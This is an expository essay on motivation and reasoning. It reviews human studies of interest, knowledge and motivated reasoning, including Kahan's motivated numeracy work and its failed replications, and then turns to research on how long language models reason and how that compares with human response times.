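### Changes within a person

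Even repeated measurements can mislead if they mix lasting differences between people with changes in the same person. Suppose one pupil usually rates her interest at 4 out of 5 and scores 80 on tests, while another usually rates his at 2 and scores 60. Her higher interest this year will predict her higher score next year, but only because the two pupils have always differed. To find out whether becoming more interested helps, researchers need to check whether she scores above 80 in the year after her interest rises to 5.

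Newer statistical models are meant to answer this by comparing each person with her own average. *Does motivation lead to academic success, or conversely* (2025) applied such a model to 1,042 high school students and found no sign that motivation and achievement keep raising each other. Researchers disagree about when these models are better than the older ones. The choice matters because effects in both directions can appear in one analysis of a data set and disappear in another.

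Twin studies offer another way to investigate the direction of cause. *Literacy skills seem to fuel literacy enjoyment, rather than vice versa* describes a study of 3,690 Finnish twins aged 12. Teachers rated the twins' literacy skills, and the twins rated how much they enjoyed reading and writing. Genes accounted for about 70% of the variation in skill and the twins' shared surroundings for about 20%, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 between identical twins' skills. For enjoyment, the figures were 35% and 20%, which implies a correlation of about 0.55.

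The method depends on identical twins being more similar in skill (a correlation of 0.90) than in enjoyment (0.55). Suppose that skill and enjoyment correlate 0.40 in the same child. If skill causes enjoyment, the correlation between one twin's skill and the other's enjoyment should be 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. If enjoyment causes skill, it should be 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. In the model that best fitted the Finnish data, skill affected enjoyment, but enjoyment did not affect skill.

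Erbeli, van Bergen and Hart reached a similar conclusion in *Unraveling the Relation Between Reading Comprehension and Print Exposure*, a study of 910 twins in Florida. Children's reading comprehension affected how much they read, so ability here seems to influence behaviour as well as stated enjoyment.

But the method assumes that nothing else affects both skill and enjoyment, and it is sensitive to measurement error. If 30% of the variation in the enjoyment ratings were measurement error, identical twins' true correlation in enjoyment would be about 0.79. The second prediction would then rise from 0.22 to 0.31, which is much harder to distinguish from 0.36. The studies also concern children who are still learning to read well. Even if enjoyment doesn't make twelve-year-olds better readers, it may help adults improve at hobbies they have chosen.

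These results complicate investment theory. If children come to like what they are good at, ability affects where they spend their time as well as how much they gain from it. This also makes it harder to match goals by how much a person values them, since she may value success in mathematics partly because she has often succeeded at it.

### Interest as a loop

Some of the confusion about cause and effect may come from treating interest as a single thing inside a person. Murayama and Jach (2025) call this the black-box problem in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*. A psychologist who says that a boy studies beetles because he has a need for competence or an interest in beetles can predict that he will study them again tomorrow, but she hasn't explained what produces the behaviour.

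The problem also affects long-term studies. To estimate how motivation affects examination results, a researcher has to hold other things constant, but it may be unclear which things are separate from motivation. Self-esteem, for example, could be a separate influence on the results or part of what it means to feel competent. Murayama and colleagues measured intrinsic motivation partly by asking pupils whether they invested a lot of effort in mathematics because they were interested in it, so a high score could reflect effort as well as interest. Field experiments on motivation raise a similar question. They have found benefits of about half a standard deviation on average, but experiments based on theories that disagree about what motivation is have worked about equally well.

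Murayama and Jach propose describing the process instead. Their main example starts with a gap in a person's knowledge, as Loewenstein's theory of curiosity does. If filling the gap seems valuable enough, she looks for the answer. Finding it is rewarding, which makes similar information more attractive, and what she has learned reveals further gaps. The boy who learns that some beetles glow, for example, may start to wonder how they do it.

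Suppose someone starts with ten questions about beetles, and each answer raises 1.2 new ones on average. After ten rounds, they have about 62 questions. If each answer raises only 0.8 on average, they have about one left and will probably soon lose interest. A small difference in how well a subject suits them, or in how well a teacher explains it, could therefore determine whether they develop a lifelong interest.

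No part of this system represents an interest in beetles, although an observer would naturally say that the boy has one. This resembles Belrose and Pope's view that a goal can be a convenient summary of behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether interest or knowledge comes first, perhaps because each sustains the other and a questionnaire may measure only one part of the loop.

Murayama and Jach think psychologists can still talk about motivation. They accept that questionnaires about it predict important outcomes, and that their own example still assumes a tendency to seek rewarding information. The loop is one possible mechanism, but long-term studies have not yet consistently supported it. If it worked strongly in schools, earlier interest should usually predict later achievement, but the average effect of interest and similar motives was close to zero. Pupils may have little chance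 to follow their interests when they have to study what is on a timetable.

### Baseball and reading

Knowledge can make a large difference to what people understand, however they acquired it. In 1988, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie tested this with 64 junior high school students in four equal groups, based on whether they were good or poor readers and whether they knew a lot or little about baseball.

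The students silently read an account of half an inning, one team's turn to bat. They re-enacted it with small figures and retold it in their own words. After doing something else for a while, they summarised the game and sorted sentences from the passage by importance. Students who knew more about baseball did better on every measure. According to Shanahan on Literacy, knowledge of the game contributed more to their understanding than reading ability did.

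Knowledge also seemed to help good and poor readers about equally. But each group had only 16 students, and an estimate of how much more knowledge helps one kind of reader than the other is twice as imprecise as an estimate of how much it helps on average. The researchers could therefore easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Some context on context* (2020) warns that many people know this small study only from simplified accounts, which can lead to teaching methods that have little to do with the research. The study does not show, for instance, that reading ability is unimportant. All the students read about the same sport, and good readers would have had the advantage on a passage about a subject none of them knew.

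The researchers also did not control which students knew about baseball. Students who knew the game well probably also liked it, so they may have read the passage more attentively. A follow-up could separate the effects of knowledge and attention by teaching the rules of an unfamiliar sport to a random half of the students. Paying everyone for a good summary would probably not close the gap between students who knew the game and those who didn't, because even the large bonuses in Nairobi mostly failed to help people who lacked the right method.

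Other research also suggests that knowledge improves performance. Poor readers usually fall furthest behind good readers in remembering the central ideas of a text, but this particular weakness disappeared when both groups already knew something about the topic. Comparisons of experts and novices have also found that knowing a subject can make up for low general aptitude on tasks in that subject. As investment theory predicts, someone with less general ability can do better than someone with more if she has spent enough time on the subject.

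### Past goals and present goals

The student who played football watched hundreds of matches because she wanted to win or to be with her friends, not to understand regression to the mean. Those goals led her to learn how much a player's form varies, and she can now use that knowledge for purposes she never had in mind, such as answering a psychologist's question, choosing players for a rival team or writing a novel about a coach.

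Interests thus help determine which knowledge a person builds, but she can then use that knowledge for any goal in the domain that requires it. In the earlier formula, her capacity for a task depends on the goals she pursued in the past, while her present goal affects how much of that capacity she uses. Two people who adopt the same goal today and value it equally may therefore differ greatly in skill because they had different interests ten years ago.

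This is a limited form of content-dependent competence. Our barrister would do better with a law case than with a theatre production, even if she valued success in both equally. But knowledge can't cause a difference in performance when two goals involve the same task, as in the anagram test.

The distinction is also compatible with goals being replaceable. If the barrister were given a new goal and nothing else about her changed, she would still know the law. Her knowledge would be just as useful to a client she despised. But the new goal would be much harder for her if it required a subject that none of her old goals had led her to study.

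Knowledge that people learned for one purpose may be less flexible than this suggests. The young traders in India mostly couldn't use their arithmetic on school sums, and the barrister may keep judging facts by whether they would help her win. The research on interests and knowledge provides little evidence on how well people adapt such knowledge to other purposes.

To separate the effects of past and present interest, a researcher could compare people who followed football for years and then lost interest with people who have just become keen on it. The lapsed fans should explain Harold's disappointing try-outs better if knowledge matters most, and the newcomers should do better if present interest matters most. Paying both groups the same for a good answer would reduce the difference in how much they value success, while the newcomers would still have watched fewer matches.

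In the simple version of investment theory, a newcomer who has the lapsed fan's ability but starts 700 hours behind would catch up in 70 weeks by studying ten hours a week, if the fan neither learned nor forgot anything in that time. Whether she keeps studying that long depends on how much she still wants to know about football after the first few weeks.

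## Experiments on motivated reasoning

A longtime football fan may know how much luck affects a single match, but remember it only when her own team loses. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, reasoning influenced by a wish for a particular conclusion. If it is common, how well people reason may depend on which answer they hope for, as well as on their ability and how much they want to be right.

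### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. An accountant checking whether a firm is solvent normally has an accuracy goal, but if the firm belongs to her brother, she may also have the directional goal of finding it solvent.

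Accuracy goals usually make people think more carefully. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions. After reading some of a stranger's answers to a personality test, they also wrote more complex descriptions of the stranger and predicted the other answers better. The expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information, so it probably changed how they took the information in. But wanting to be accurate can make judgements worse. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

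Kunda argues that people with directional goals can't simply believe whatever they like, because they try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer. If they can't build one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. But a wish can bias what they remember, so that a student who hopes to do well at university recalls her good exam results and not her bad ones. It can also affect when they stop looking for evidence and which rule or test they apply, as when the football fan thinks of luck after a defeat and of skill after a win. Each step may be sensible in itself, so people feel objective throughout.

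### When to stop checking

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on when people stop gathering evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of them. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that green meant no deficiency waited much longer before they accepted the result.

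Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from information on cards, which they turned over one at a time. Most of the cards reflected badly on the student. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, while those who disliked the student soon stopped.

Checking only unwelcome results produces a bias, even if it is reasonable to check each alarming result. Suppose a clerk adds up 100 columns of expenses and gets ten totals wrong, five too high and five too low. She hopes spending is low, so she rechecks any total that looks high and corrects those five mistakes. The five that remain all make spending look lower than it is, although she never wrote down a figure she knew to be wrong.

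### The card problem

People sometimes reach the right answer because of what they wish were true. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the card problem that Enke and colleagues used in Nairobi. In one version, the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the E and the 7 could break the rule.

Typically, only about 20% of people solve the problem. Most of the others turn over the 4 unnecessarily or forget the 7. Wason thought they look for cases that fit the rule when they should look for cases that break it.

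In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) predicted that people would do better on the task if they wanted the rule they were testing to be false. People tend to ask whether they can believe a claim they like. When they dislike a claim, they ask whether they must believe it, and look for exceptions.

In the first experiment, 44 students filled in a questionnaire and learned whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then heard about a group of monks and rabbis. Some students had to test whether everyone in the group with low lability had died early, and others whether everyone with high lability had. They saw four cards, each representing one man and showing one fact about him: low lability, high lability, early death or late death. To test the rule about low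 lability, a student needed to turn over the "low lability" and "late death" cards. In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers".

| Rule that students tested | Students | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| People with their own level of lability die early | 24 | 46% |
| People with the other level of lability die early | 20 | 10% |
| A negative stereotype of their own group | 31 | 52% |
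| A negative stereotype of another group | 25 | 16% |
| A positive stereotype of their own group | 14 | 14% |
| A positive stereotype of another group | 10 | 20% |

Almost everyone chose the obvious card, such as "low lability". The difference was in how many also chose the card that people usually forget. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain this, since students also knew the positive stereotypes of their own groups and did badly when testing them, although only 14 students tested one. The experiments were small, and the 36-point gap in the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 60 points.

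Dawson and colleagues point out that offering people money, or threatening to take it away, makes them try hard at this problem but mostly doesn't help them solve it. The students in Nairobi did no better on it when offered a month's income. But a person who wants the rule to be false looks for a counterexample, which is the right way to solve this problem. In Shenhav and colleagues' terms, the wish seems to change the identity of the control signal, not just its intensity.

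These results support content-dependent competence, because students did better on the same task when they disliked the conclusion. Instructions and context can also prompt the right method. When other researchers told people to look for violations and gave them reason to suspect the rule, about 35% solved one version. Dawson and colleagues don't expect their successful students to do better on the next abstract puzzle, since they may have found the right card without understanding the logic.

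### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether political loyalties affect how people read data. They gave each of 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these numbers:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
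|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

At first sight, gun control seems to increase crime. Crime went up in more of the cities with gun control than it went down in (223 against 75), and in more of them than of the other cities (223 against 107). But there are also more cities with gun control in the table, so one has to compare proportions:

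223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%

107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

Crime went up in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so these data support gun control. Swapping the column headings reverses the right answer without changing the numbers. Kahan and colleagues used both versions, and the policy was a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results for a skin cream, with headings for rashes that got better or worse.

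Overall, 59% of answers were wrong, which is worse than chance, because both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. The researchers also measured *numeracy*, which is skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% read the skin cream data correctly, but only 57% read the gun control data correctly.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin cream data. When the data were about gun control, people were more likely to be right if the right answer suited their side. This advantage was 25 percentage points (plus or minus 10) for those who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points (plus or minus 14) for those who had answered seven correctly. The more numerate people were therefore more divided, by 20 points (plus or minus 16).

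Numeracy helped most when the shortcut gave an unwelcome answer. In that case, more numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely to be right than less numerate ones, and the gap for liberals was 32 points. When the shortcut gave a welcome answer, the gaps were only 3 and 11 points. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people stopped at the shortcut if they liked the result and worked out the proportions if they didn't. Less numerate people often couldn't work them out, even when the correct answer would have pleased them.

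This is the same pattern as in the saliva test, except that people also differ in ability. It would mean that a clever person can be more biased than a less clever one, because she reasons better but uses that ability selectively. The evidence was less precise than these figures suggest. The 11-point gain had a margin of error of 20 points, so numeracy could have helped liberals almost as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones.

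### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan and Peters replicated the effect in a new sample, but most other researchers have not. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021).

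*Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, by Ballarini and Sloman, is one of the failed replications. It found that people favoured welcome conclusions, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. The original researchers also argued that small convenience samples could miss the effect.

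Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. Each person saw the numbers from the original study presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy went with a gain of about 11 points whether or not the answer suited them.

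Each person saw only one topic, so about 470 judged data on gun control, compared with about 555 in the original experiment. Their results pointed in the opposite direction from the original's, which weakens the objection that the group was too small. Politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, although this contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

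The 9-point effect of politics may not appear with every topic either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports an experiment in which 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the results supported.

### Expecting an answer without wanting it

People can favour a conclusion because they expect it to be true. If a clerk adds up the month's bill for office coffee and gets £4,000, she will add it up again, whereas she would have accepted £40. She would do this even if she didn't care what the office spends, because she knows roughly what the coffee costs and a mistake in her arithmetic is more likely than a bill that high.

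Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s used this argument against nearly all the evidence for motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a version of it against Kahan and colleagues' experiment. Liberals and conservatives had different beliefs about gun control before they saw the table. If more numerate people rely more on these prior beliefs, they will be more divided along political lines even if none of them cares which side is right.

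The saliva test has the same problem. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency, and a glance at the strip gives the right result 80% of the time. If the strip seems to show that a participant has the deficiency, the probability that she really has it is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If the strip seems to show that a person is ill, she is still probably healthy, so it makes sense for her to keep looking. If it seems to show that she is healthy, the probability that she is healthy is almost 99%, and she can stop. A person who wanted only the truth would therefore also spend longer on the bad news.

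One of Kahan and colleagues' results shows how much expectations may matter. People with average political views and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this and suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to be ineffective.

Expectations probably don't explain everything. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their prior beliefs and controlled for them. People were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity, and a further 6 points more likely when it matched their prior beliefs. But a few survey questions can't capture everything a person believes about police or taxes, so part of the 8 points could still come from beliefs.

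Dawson and colleagues' experiment on early death is harder to explain this way. The students had just learned their level of emotional lability. The researchers invented the link with early death and randomly assigned each student a rule to test. The students had good reason to hope that one of the rules was false, but little reason to think it more likely to be false than the other.

Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people examine arguments more closely when those arguments conflict with their prior beliefs. If prior beliefs are the only cause of this extra scrutiny, people are sensibly saving effort in the pursuit of accuracy, and the experiments provide no evidence about how goals influence reasoning. But if wishes have the same effect, two people with equal ability and identical evidence can reason differently because they hope for different things.

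### Too little thought, or thought on one side

Kahan and colleagues contrasted their theory with a simpler one, that people get political facts wrong because they understand too little science and think too hastily. Under the simpler theory, better reasoners should be more accurate on any topic and less divided by politics. Stagnaro and colleagues' results fit the first prediction but not the second, because politics had about the same effect at every level of numeracy.

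Both theories are probably partly right. Most people in Kahan and colleagues' experiment misread even the skin cream data, which gave them no political reason to prefer either answer, so a difficult problem and a tempting shortcut explain many of the mistakes. Politics seems to have caused additional mistakes.

Paying people for correct answers could help separate these causes. If people are merely hasty, payment should improve their answers whether or not the correct answer is welcome. If they know the correct answer but give the one that favors their party, even a small payment might get them to give the correct one. If they sincerely misread the table because they stopped reasoning too early, payment should help only those who can work out proportions and suspect their first answer is wrong.

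The evidence is limited. Kunda concludes that wanting to be accurate reduces some biases, but that incentives have failed to remove others, probably because people had no better method or didn't realise they needed one. In one experiment she describes, people who expected to date a man used better methods to work out what influenced his decisions about dating. That task, like Kahan and colleagues' table, required people to judge how two things vary together. But Kunda notes that they may also have had a directional goal, hoping that he would like them. More recently, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina studied how incentives affect motivated numeracy during the pandemic. Stagnaro and colleagues count their experiment among the failed replications, and it is hard to learn whether money removes the effect when the effect may not exist.

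### How people fool themselves

A common explanation of motivated reasoning is that it helped our ancestors win arguments, because people defend themselves more convincingly if they believe their own excuses. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Wentworth objects that people also fool themselves when nobody else is involved. For example, when he is playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening, he knows he should go to bed, but it occurs to him that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, or that half an hour won't matter. People also make excuses when an apology would serve them better.

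Wentworth suggests that humans have an older planner that looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that considers the long term, including reputation. When someone is playing a game, for example, the older planner tries out thoughts until it finds one that persuades the newer planner to let the game continue. He thinks this is a fault with no benefit of its own, and that it exists because long-range planning is too recent for evolution to have made the two planners work well together.

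Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation. He thinks the brain plans by searching for thoughts that seem good and dropping those that seem bad. This usually works well, because good plans seem good, but it also rewards people for not thinking about unpleasant possibilities. Anxiety partly corrects this by forcing attention back to a threat.

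The two accounts are compatible, as another commenter pointed out, but they differ on when to expect self-deception. Wentworth's account fits best when self-deception brings a quick reward, such as another hour of play. A commenter objected that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets and competitors overrate their chances, although neither seems to gain anything soon unless the belief is itself pleasant. Byrnes can easily explain these cases, since a hopeful thought seems good. The saliva test is harder for him to explain, because people faced with bad news kept staring at the strip instead of putting it out of their minds. He could answer that anxiety held their attention, but he would then need to predict when people will avoid a threat and when they will examine it.

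Neither Byrnes nor Wentworth tested his account with an experiment. Byrnes expects other mammals to engage in motivated reasoning too, though he asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse was deceiving itself. Wentworth links motivated reasoning to a kind of planning that he thinks is mostly human.

### A goal that nobody stated

Kahan and colleagues argue that people who misread political data may be reasoning well in the service of another goal. Suppose a voter's opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether her country adopts a gun law, and the right law is worth £10,000 to her. The correct opinion is then worth a tenth of a penny to her through its effect on the law. But if she forms an opinion that her friends despise, she could lose their trust, and perhaps her job. It may therefore be rational for her to believe whatever her group believes, even if everyone is worse off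 when whole groups do the same.

On this view, the experiments aren't evidence against a goal slot, because the researchers asked participants to interpret a table, but the goal in the slot was to stay in good standing with the participants' group.

This argument has lost some of its support. Kahan and colleagues expected the best reasoners to be the most partisan, since they are best at finding evidence for what their group believes. That result has mostly failed to replicate. Participants also answered an online survey, so their friends would never see their answers. Kahan could reply that people can't easily hold one belief in private and another in public, so reasoning in their group's favour becomes a habit. But a habit that continues when it no longer serves its purpose looks less like the skilful pursuit of a goal.

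Researchers can also explain almost any mistake by inventing a hidden goal that it serves. To avoid this, they would have to change the supposed goal and predict the result. For example, they could tell some participants that members of their own party would see their answers, and others that only strangers from abroad would. If the goal is standing within the party, politics should affect the first group's answers more.

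Wentworth's and Byrnes's accounts are harder to reconcile with a goal slot. If Wentworth is right, replacing the goal of a person's long-range planner would leave the short-range planner in place, which would soon start producing excuses to neglect the new goal. If Byrnes is right, what a person wants affects which thoughts she keeps, and therefore what she believes. Carlsmith's "goal-pursuing engine" includes knowledge of the world, so a new goal would gradually change the engine too.

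The anagram test can't detect any of this, because the volunteer has no reason to hope for one solution over another. A researcher could test for it by paying her £20 in every round in which she correctly reports whether a set of accounts contains an error. In half of the rounds, the animal shelter would receive £35 if the accounts were correct, and in the other half it would receive £35 if they contained an error. The donation would not depend on her report, so lying would not help the animals. The two kinds of round would come in random order, so her prior beliefs about the accounts would be the same in both. If she still missed more errors when she hoped there were none, the most likely explanation would be that she had stopped checking as soon as the accounts looked right.

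## Experiments on language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can have it check the same set of accounts thousands of times while changing one sentence in its instructions. It has no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a human volunteer would remember the accounts and get tired after a few hours. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer. Researchers count its tokens (words or pieces of words) as a rough measure of how much work the model has done.

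### Learning how long to reason

Developers often teach models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, length costs nothing, so training can favour much longer reasoning for a tiny gain in accuracy. A developer can change this by charging for every token:

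reward = correct − c × tokens

Here *correct* is 1 or 0 and c is the penalty per token. If c is 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens add a penalty of 0.1, so they are worth using only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy after n tokens is 1 − 0.5e^(−n/1000). This is the same curve as for the volunteer who judged sums, with tokens in place of control.

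| Charge per token | Best length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.00025 | 693 | 75% |
| 0.0001 | 1,609 | 90% |
| 0.000025 | 2,996 | 97.5% |

The volunteer reached these accuracies when a right answer was worth 2, 4, 10 and 40 to her. Dividing the charge by four has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying the reward by four. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the general aim of such methods as performance minus a weighted penalty for computing. Shenhav and colleagues' equation for people has the same form.

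The penalty for longer reasoning differs from a human effort cost in two ways. First, the developer sets it, so nobody has to infer it from performance, but it doesn't show what the model would find effortful without it. Second, it applies only during training. When a customer later asks the model a question, there is no reward or penalty, and the model reasons for as long as training has made likely. A person's effort costs, by contrast, keep changing while she works, for example when she gets tired or a friend distracts her with pictures of a villa.

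Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to reason for a requested length. They added a request such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and used the reward

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a right answer gets a reward of 0.85 whether it takes 500 tokens or 1,500. The reward therefore penalizes missing the requested length, not reasoning itself. In a second version, the request sets only a maximum, and right answers generally get a higher reward the fewer tokens they take, which is closer to penalizing effort.

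The average length of the model's reasoning was within about 3% of the length requested on mathematics, but 20–40% off on other subjects. Each doubling of the length added roughly the same amount of accuracy, so each extra token added less than the one before. Length mattered less on a test of general knowledge, probably because more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. The students in Nairobi had a similar problem when they spent longer on questions they didn't know the method for.

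L1's first version comes close to equal deployment by design, since it uses the same number of tokens on every problem if the requested length is the same. This wastes some tokens on easy problems. The version with a maximum length was about as accurate as a comparable model without length control, and often used as little as half the tokens of the first version.

According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), that model's developers also used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *ThinkPrune* describes a stricter rule that gives no reward to answers unfinished at the limit. This rule halved the length of one model's reasoning on a mathematics competition, and performance dropped by only 2%.

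### Human seconds and model tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how long people took over problems with how many tokens models wrote. They used seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to working out how a pattern of coloured squares changes. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the researchers counted tokens because the time a model takes depends more on its hardware than on the problem.

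Within each of the seven kinds of problem, the model DeepSeek-R1 tended to reason at greater length on problems that took people longer (average r = 0.57), with response times accounting for about a third of the variation in length. Average response time and reasoning length for each kind were even more closely correlated (r = 0.97). Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and the model, and the coloured squares were the most. Because the correlation between averages is based on only seven points, its true value could plausibly be as low as 0.80.

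Three groups of critics replied in 2026. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed how much the open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned, or removed its reasoning altogether. This hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have learned from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern.

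The other two objections concern what a chain of thought is. Yueqing Hu argued that the text may be scaffolding that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two things can behave alike but work differently.

De Varda and colleagues answered each letter. They told Vankov's group that length is related to accuracy and reflects what makes a problem complex. They told Hu that the text need not be a faithful record for its length to predict how long people think. They said the match with humans reflects what problems demand and does not prove that people and models solve them by the same steps, and they accepted that more evidence was needed.

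This defence is reasonable, but it makes the finding less relevant to motivation. A long sum has more steps than a short one, so an accountant who loves her work and one who hates it would both take longer over the long one. A similar pattern of difficulty therefore does not show similar motives.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether the match with human response times depends on a model's *effort setting*, which lets users ask for more or less reasoning. They ran two sizes of gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The average match hardly changed (0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on a transformed scale). But the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so little could have disturbed the match. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

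Comparing harder and easier sums, such as sums with and without carrying, was more informative. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons, including nearly all of those between one-digit and two-digit numbers. This conflicts with Vankov and colleagues' finding, though they used only 12 sums and Hu and Wang used 168. Carrying slowed people down when the sums were written in numerals but not reliably when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

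Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment that bears on Vankov and colleagues' explanation. When researchers trained models only to imitate the reasoning of others, the match with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If the match came only from copying the length of examples, imitation should have preserved it better.

### When an attempt is failing

People often stop working on a problem when they no longer expect to solve it. Comparing easy and hard problems can miss this, since someone might spend longer on hard problems in general but abandon the hopeless ones. Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) therefore reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

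On the puzzles with coloured squares, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts contained more text than their successful ones. On questions that test intuitive reasoning, the models' successful attempts were about 28% shorter than their failed ones, while people's were about 10% longer, although the human difference could be due to chance. Results on the third task, on relations between things, were mixed. In separate analyses, successful attempts were longer for both people and models, but each model made only five to eight mistakes.

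Some of the people who failed the puzzles had worked hard on them. Among failed attempts, the slowest quarter had a median of 79 changes to the grid, compared with 16 for the fastest quarter. Wang suggests that people persist selectively, ending some attempts early and continuing others that still fail. This fits the formal model's account of expected efficacy, in which a person who thinks effort won't help saves it for something else. A language model trained without a length penalty isn't penalized for continuing.

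The data can't show that any one person or model behaves this way. The records don't identify the participants, so diligent people may have both taken longer and succeeded more often. Each model attempted each problem once, so the comparison is between models, and a weaker model could write more and fail more often on the same problem.

### Wasted and harmful reasoning

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models on questions that a bright school pupil could answer. With long reasoning, the models took 5 to 20 times as long as when they answered directly, often with little or no gain. The researchers also varied the difficulty, with these results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

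| Questions | Correct, direct answer | Correct, long reasoning | Words, direct answer | Words, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest school mathematics | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Hardest school mathematics | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Easiest questions about dates | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Middle level of questions about dates | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Hardest questions about dates | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

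Zhang and colleagues conclude that long reasoning helps only in a narrow middle range, because easy tasks don't need it and the hardest are beyond the model. Their figures clearly support the claim about easy tasks. The claim about the hardest tasks is less convincing, since the gain on dates was largest at the hardest level, at 37 percentage points. Even there, the model got more than half of the questions wrong after writing more than 3,000 words.

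More reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after each step of their reasoning and made them answer at once. Many models that ended with a wrong answer would have given the right one if stopped earlier. On a test of reading diagrams, the model R1-VL got 80.3% right when it finished its reasoning, but 88.1% when the researchers stopped it at its first right answer.

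No user could stop a model at that point without already knowing the answer, so 88.1% is an upper limit. It may also include lucky guesses, because a model that switches between four options will sometimes land on the right one, and the researchers would count this as an answer it later lost. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should matter most in multiple-choice questions, yet models lost right answers more often when they had to write their own answers (24% against 11%). Simply cutting the reasoning short saved a lot of text but did not prevent these losses.

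The usual worry about people is that they will think too little about goals they don't care about. These results show that the amount of reasoning is a poor measure of its quality, at least in models. If a model wrote twice as much for one purpose as for another, a researcher would still have to check whether its answers were more accurate.

### Changing method as problems grow

Wu and colleagues claim that current models use the same approach whatever the difficulty, writing too much for trivial problems and too little for hard ones. This can be consistent with De Varda and colleagues' finding that models write more for harder problems, since a model can do that and still write far too much for easy ones.

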